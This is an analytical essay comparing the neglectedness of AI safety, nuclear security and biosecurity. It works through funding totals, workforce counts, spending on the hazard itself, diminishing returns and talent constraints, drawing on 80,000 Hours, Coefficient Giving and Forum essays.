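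When comparing two fields, only the ratio between their targeted fractions of spending matters. AI safety is more neglected than nuclear security unless its money is at least 5.4 times as well targeted. The threshold for biosecurity is 70 times, or about 35 if worldwide spending on outbreaks is $64 billion instead of $130 billion. The starting figures imply ratios of 10 for nuclear security and 130 for biosecurity. Most AI safety grants come from funders who set out to prevent catastrophes, so a ratio of 10 is believable for nuclear security, but so is 4. The ratio of 130 for biosecurity is harder to defend, because ordinary preparedness often helps against extreme pandemics too.

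A discount is also appropriate only for a donor who can choose better projects than average. If a fraction q of nuclear spending S is useful, the effective total is qS. Under logarithmic returns, a fully useful extra dollar is then worth k/(qS), where k is a constant. If the extra dollar is only as useful as the average one, its value is q times that, or k/S, and the discount cancels out. The $1 billion figure is therefore right for a donor with a project aimed directly at preventing a large nuclear war. For someone considering a typical job in a government nuclear programme, the right figure is $10 billion, which makes nuclear security 5.4 times less neglected than AI safety.

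### Whose money and which work

Excluding government money makes AI safety the least neglected of the three fields by a wide margin. Its gap with biosecurity is smaller than the $38 million estimate for 2020–2023 implied, because private biosecurity funding has grown quickly. Coefficient Giving, which reports its biosecurity grants separately from its AI commitments, made $30 million in biosecurity grants in 2024, $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million in 2026 by September. Using the 2026 figure, AI safety receives at most 12 times as much private money as biosecurity, compared with 49 times under the earlier estimate. It still receives about 62 times as much as nuclear security.

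Counting all government money without discounts moves AI safety from last place to first, as does cutting its own total by 90%. The disagreement between Grilo and Ruhl about how much government spending to count for nuclear security therefore also affects AI safety's rank.

Counting more kinds of spending as AI safety has much less effect. Company safety teams add about $48 million at the staff numbers McAleese listed in 2025. The British institute's first £100 million, counted in a single year, adds about $130 million, and its American counterpart adds $10 million. Academic research adds $1 million, by McAleese's best guess, and a year's share of NVIDIA's computing pledge adds $50 million. Together these raise the AI total by 13%, to $2.09 billion.

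The 2026 sum still omits some newer funding. Manifund mentions AI Forge, a joint programme of the US defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation, which gives universities one-year awards of about $1.5 million. Twenty awards would add $30 million. The estimate for company teams could also be much too low, because it predates the latest growth in AI companies. But after a 90% cut, AI safety funding would exceed $1 billion only if its full total passed $10 billion, which is $8 billion more than the 2026 sum.

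For nuclear security, the choice of what to count matters more. A strict count of work on war between nuclear powers might include the American arms control bureau, the test-ban organisation, the UN disarmament office and private donors. Their budgets total $173 million if the bureau's is $8 million, or $196 million if it is $31.2 million, Ruhl's older figure. This omits foreign ministries, most defence departments and all direct spending by Russia and China, so the true total must be higher. Nuclear security would lose first place only if the total exceeded $1 billion, and would fall behind AI only if it exceeded $1.85 billion.

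Narrowing the nuclear total to large wars is more defensible than narrowing the AI total to alignment and control. Large wars account for most of the expected harm from nuclear weapons, so the narrower problem is almost as big as the original one. The narrower AI total leaves out the misuse of AI and its use to concentrate power, which could be a large part of the danger.

### Comparing people

AI safety looks more neglected when measured by the number of people working on it. 80,000 Hours puts the nuclear workforce at 20,000, which is 7 to 18 times the estimates of 1,100 to 3,000 for AI safety. But the nuclear figure is the $1 billion spending estimate divided by a $50,000 salary, while the AI safety figures are counts of people. The same division would give AI safety 37,000 workers, about 12 times the highest estimate.

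AI safety would still have fewer people than the lower nuclear estimate of 7,200, which is based on the Arms Control Association's costs. If converting spending to headcount overstates the nuclear workforce as much as it does the AI safety workforce, nuclear security would have 600 to 1,600 people, and it would be unclear which field has more. The nuclear error is probably smaller, because AI safety groups pay their staff more and spend heavily on computing.

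The order may reverse if only people outside government are counted. The 80,000 Hours profile identifies about 100 nuclear workers at non-governmental groups and in the effective altruism movement, whereas about 970 of the AI safety workers McAleese counted work outside government. The nuclear number covers only three of the largest groups, so the real gap is smaller. 80,000 Hours describes public health and biosecurity as larger and better established than AI safety, but that category includes many people who work on ordinary disease, so biosecurity is hard to rank.

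### Measuring against the hazard

Some estimates compare safety spending with the spending that creates the danger. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the 2026 capital spending plans of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at $720–740 billion. That is about $390 for every dollar that funders expect to give to AI safety in a year.

The nuclear equivalent is spending on nuclear weapons, which the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons estimated at $119 billion for 2025, up 19% in a year (Le Poidevin 2026, Reuters). If $1 billion goes to risk reduction, the ratio of weapons spending to risk reduction is 119 to 1, which makes AI safety about three times more neglected on this measure. If $10 billion goes to risk reduction, the nuclear ratio falls to 12 to 1.

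The AI investment figure is imprecise because it includes warehouses and ordinary cloud computing, and leaves out researchers' salaries and all spending by other developers. AI safety would still rank as more neglected than nuclear security as long as at least 30% of the companies' spending, or $220 billion, helps to advance AI. Biosecurity has no equivalent figure, because nobody spends money to cause natural outbreaks, and the research that could help someone engineer a pathogen also produces vaccines.

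In 2017 Wiblin estimated that spending on AI development was over 100 times spending on AI safety, and Hilton's central guess in 2022 implied a ratio of more than 200. The two ratios use different measures of AI development, so they do not form a reliable trend, but they do suggest that investment in AI has kept pace with a very large increase in safety funding.

Hazard spending affects the value of an extra dollar spent on the problem only if it makes the problem larger or harder to solve, because it is not itself a term in the formula. Faster AI investment could do both by bringing dangerous systems sooner and leaving less time to prepare. An analyst who has already raised the estimate of AI risk for that reason would count the same fact twice by also raising the neglectedness score.

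### What growth has done to the value of a dollar

AI safety funding has grown from about $10 million in 2017 to $1.85 billion. If returns are logarithmic, an extra dollar is now worth about 1/185 as much, unless the problem's scale or solvability has risen. Cumulative spending, which is a better measure for research, has grown by a similar factor. The total in Manifund's Trace database is $3.5 billion, about 170 times the total of roughly $21 million in Farquhar's figures for 2014–2017.

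The scale of AI risk may have risen. The 80,000 Hours profile says powerful AI now looks closer, which probably raises the risk because there is less time to solve the problems. It also reports that Joe Carlsmith, whose research informed much of the profile, first estimated a 5% chance of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 and later raised this to above 10%.

A doubling of the risk falls far short of a factor of 185. In 2017, 80,000 Hours judged that doubling the effort on AI safety would reduce the risk by about 1%. If the risk has since doubled, doubling the effort would have to remove about 93% of it for an extra dollar to be worth as much as in 2017. If the risk has risen tenfold, doubling the effort would have to remove 19%. The field has better tools and real systems to study, so solvability may well have improved, but an improvement from 1% to even 19% is very unlikely.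 If the logarithmic formula is right, an AI safety dollar buys much less than it did in 2017.

A dollar could do more good in AI safety than in nuclear security, even though spending on AI safety is 1.85 times as high. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and AI experts put it at 3%. The tournament's median estimates for a nuclear catastrophe that leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive were 0.07% and 0.55%. In both pairs of estimates, the AI risk is about 5.4 times larger. If the two problems are equally solvable, a dollar would therefore do almost three times as much good in AI safety.

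The result reverses if only private money is counted. AI safety then has 62 times as much funding as nuclear security, and a dollar for nuclear security would be worth about 11 times as much as one for AI safety. That multiple holds only if private donors can affect all of the nuclear risk. If they can affect less than an eleventh of it, AI safety ranks higher again.

Extinction is also only one way to measure scale. 80,000 Hours thinks there is roughly a 1 in 10 chance that a nuclear catastrophe kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100, while tournament estimates for a biological catastrophe are 1–3%. By that measure, nuclear security clearly ranks above biosecurity instead of tying with it.

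### Whether returns diminish at all

All of this assumes that an extra dollar does less good in a larger field. The Effective Altruism Forum essay *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* questions whether this holds for charity. Competition pushes companies to a size at which returns stop increasing, because a company whose costs fall as it grows can undercut its rivals and take their customers. A charity in the same position may struggle to convince donors that growth would lower its costs, so it can stay below that size for years.

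Broi, in *Effective Altruism and Systemic Change*, also challenges the assumption of diminishing returns and the related idea that the easiest opportunities are taken first. Feng suggests that returns might rise because some interventions become more useful as more people adopt them. Feng's examples include AI safety laws, since a standard shared by many countries does more than one country's rule. Feng expects returns to diminish when projects are independent, as when campaigners persuade one company at a time to stop keeping hens in cages.

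*Against neglectedness* also considers problems where work brings no benefit until it is finished, such as developing a vaccine or a method for making advanced AI reliably safe. If the job takes a fixed amount of work, the last hour is worth no more than the first, and the amount of work already done doesn't affect the value of doing more. The essay adds that early research can reveal opportunities that take few resources, so a field may become more productive as it grows.

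A commenter on the first essay replied that research, lobbying and campaign spending all show diminishing returns. The essay's author disputed the evidence. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, but each researcher now adds about 58,000 times as many transistors a year. Whether returns have diminished depends on whether the benefit comes from the percentage increase or from the number of transistors added.

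The transistor example is a poor model for preventing catastrophes because chips can keep improving for decades, whereas nobody can remove more than 100% of a risk. Returns to reducing a risk must therefore diminish eventually. Work that brings no benefit until it is finished can also have logarithmic expected returns if nobody knows how much of it is needed. Suppose the total cost is equally likely to be $10 million to $100 million, $100 million to $1 billion, or $1 billion to $10 billion. The chance that the next dollar completes the work is then roughly inversely proportional to the total already spent, at least until spending approaches the top of the range.

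Increasing returns are most plausible in fields with fewer than about 100 people, a threshold suggested by 80,000 Hours. AI safety was below that threshold in 2017 but now has at least ten times that many people. The possibility of increasing returns therefore weakens the claim that a dollar was worth 185 times more in 2017, but there is little reason to expect them in AI safety as a whole today. Small specialties, such as preventing the use of AI to concentrate power, could still have increasing returns.

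Fields may also differ in how quickly returns diminish. Oesterheld (2020), in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*, argues that the curves describing diminishing returns vary in scale and shape, so it is hard to convert a spending total into the value of the next dollar. *Against neglectedness* argues that returns should diminish more slowly in larger problems, such as building a robust system of global governance, than in smaller ones, such as eliminating schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease.

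If the value of a dollar is inversely proportional to the square root of spending, growth in AI spending since 2017 has reduced the value of an AI dollar about 14-fold instead of 185-fold. A dollar in either of the two $1 billion fields would then be worth 1.4 times an AI dollar, not 1.85 times, everything else being equal. The order in the table stays the same for any declining curve that all three fields share. If AI's curve is flatter than the others, the spending totals alone don't determine the order.

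### When low spending is a warning

A field may be small because informed donors looked at it and found little worth funding. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* models this with a cause's impact equal to (p + u) × ln r, where r is existing spending, p is the importance and tractability a donor can see, and u is the part the donor cannot see. An extra dollar is worth (p + u)/r.

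Suppose two causes look equally good to a new donor, with p equal to 1, but one receives $10 million and the other $100 million. If the donor's impression is right, a dollar does ten times as much good in the less-funded cause. If other funders know that the better-funded cause is really three times better, the advantage shrinks to 3.3 times, and if it is ten times better, the advantage disappears. We would expect no advantage if all the other donors were well informed and shared the new donor's values, because they would move money until every funded cause was equally good at the margin.

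The essay recommends looking for causes that others neglect for reasons unrelated to impact, particularly different values. The commenter agreed, and said that people who use neglectedness in practice do ask why a problem is neglected. Governments, for example, have little reason to pay for the safety of foreigners or future generations. This supports work on all three risks but does not help much in choosing between them.

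The fields differ more in why their totals are low. If the MacArthur Foundation left nuclear security mainly because of internal politics, as Rohlfing and Ruhl believe, the lack of private money is only weak evidence against the field. By the same logic, fast growth in AI safety funding is partly good news. Coefficient Giving describes its rising grants as a sign that it is finding many opportunities worth funding. But Coefficient Giving supplies more than half of the expected 2026 total, so the increase largely reflects one organisation's judgement and is much weaker evidence than agreement among many independent donors would be.

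The essay also criticises how 80,000 Hours used its old scores. The solvability scores hardly varied between problems, so neglectedness strongly influenced the totals. If other funders know something about which problems are solvable, the less funded problems should have received lower solvability scores on average.

### When money is not the constraint

Extra money achieves little if nobody is available to spend it well. Coefficient Giving says that staff time is the main limit on its work, and that AI safety and biosecurity have more promising projects than people to work on them. On this view, a low headcount is a better reason to enter AI safety than a low budget.

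In reply to *Against neglectedness*, someone from 80,000 Hours proposed modelling effective resources as the square root of funding multiplied by the square root of talent. With logarithmic returns, the value of an extra worker then depends only on the number of workers, and the value of an extra dollar only on the number of dollars. AI safety has grown from about 100 people in 2017 to between 1,100 and 3,000. Under this model, the value of an extra worker would therefore have fallen 11- to 30-fold, and the value of an extra dollar 185-fold.

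Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* nevertheless argues that total funding is too low, and that outside donors can typically make grants two to five times as cost-effective as the marginal AI safety grant from Good Ventures, the organisation's main funder. One reason is that Good Ventures is not well placed to support some organisations.

If the multiplier is right, AI safety is less crowded for outside donors than its $1.85 billion total implies. Dividing that total by two to five gives an equivalent of $370–930 million, which would make AI safety more neglected than both $1 billion fields. Coefficient Giving has an interest in the claim because it advises such donors. Nobody has published a similar multiplier for nuclear security, but donors there may also have an advantage, since the nuclear consortium turned away more than $60 million in proposals that its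 members considered promising.

Timing also matters. Coefficient Giving expects a wave of new philanthropic money and argues that funding now is worth more than funding in two years, because organisations need time to hire and plan. The logarithmic formula also favours earlier funding, since a dollar given after spending has doubled is worth half as much.

For someone choosing a career, personal fit may matter more than any of these totals. *Against neglectedness* argues that a few unusual people solve a disproportionate share of problems, so the useful comparison is between combinations of person and cause. 80,000 Hours replied that its framework already allows personal fit to make up to a 100-fold difference between causes. Neglectedness makes less than a twofold difference in the starting figures.
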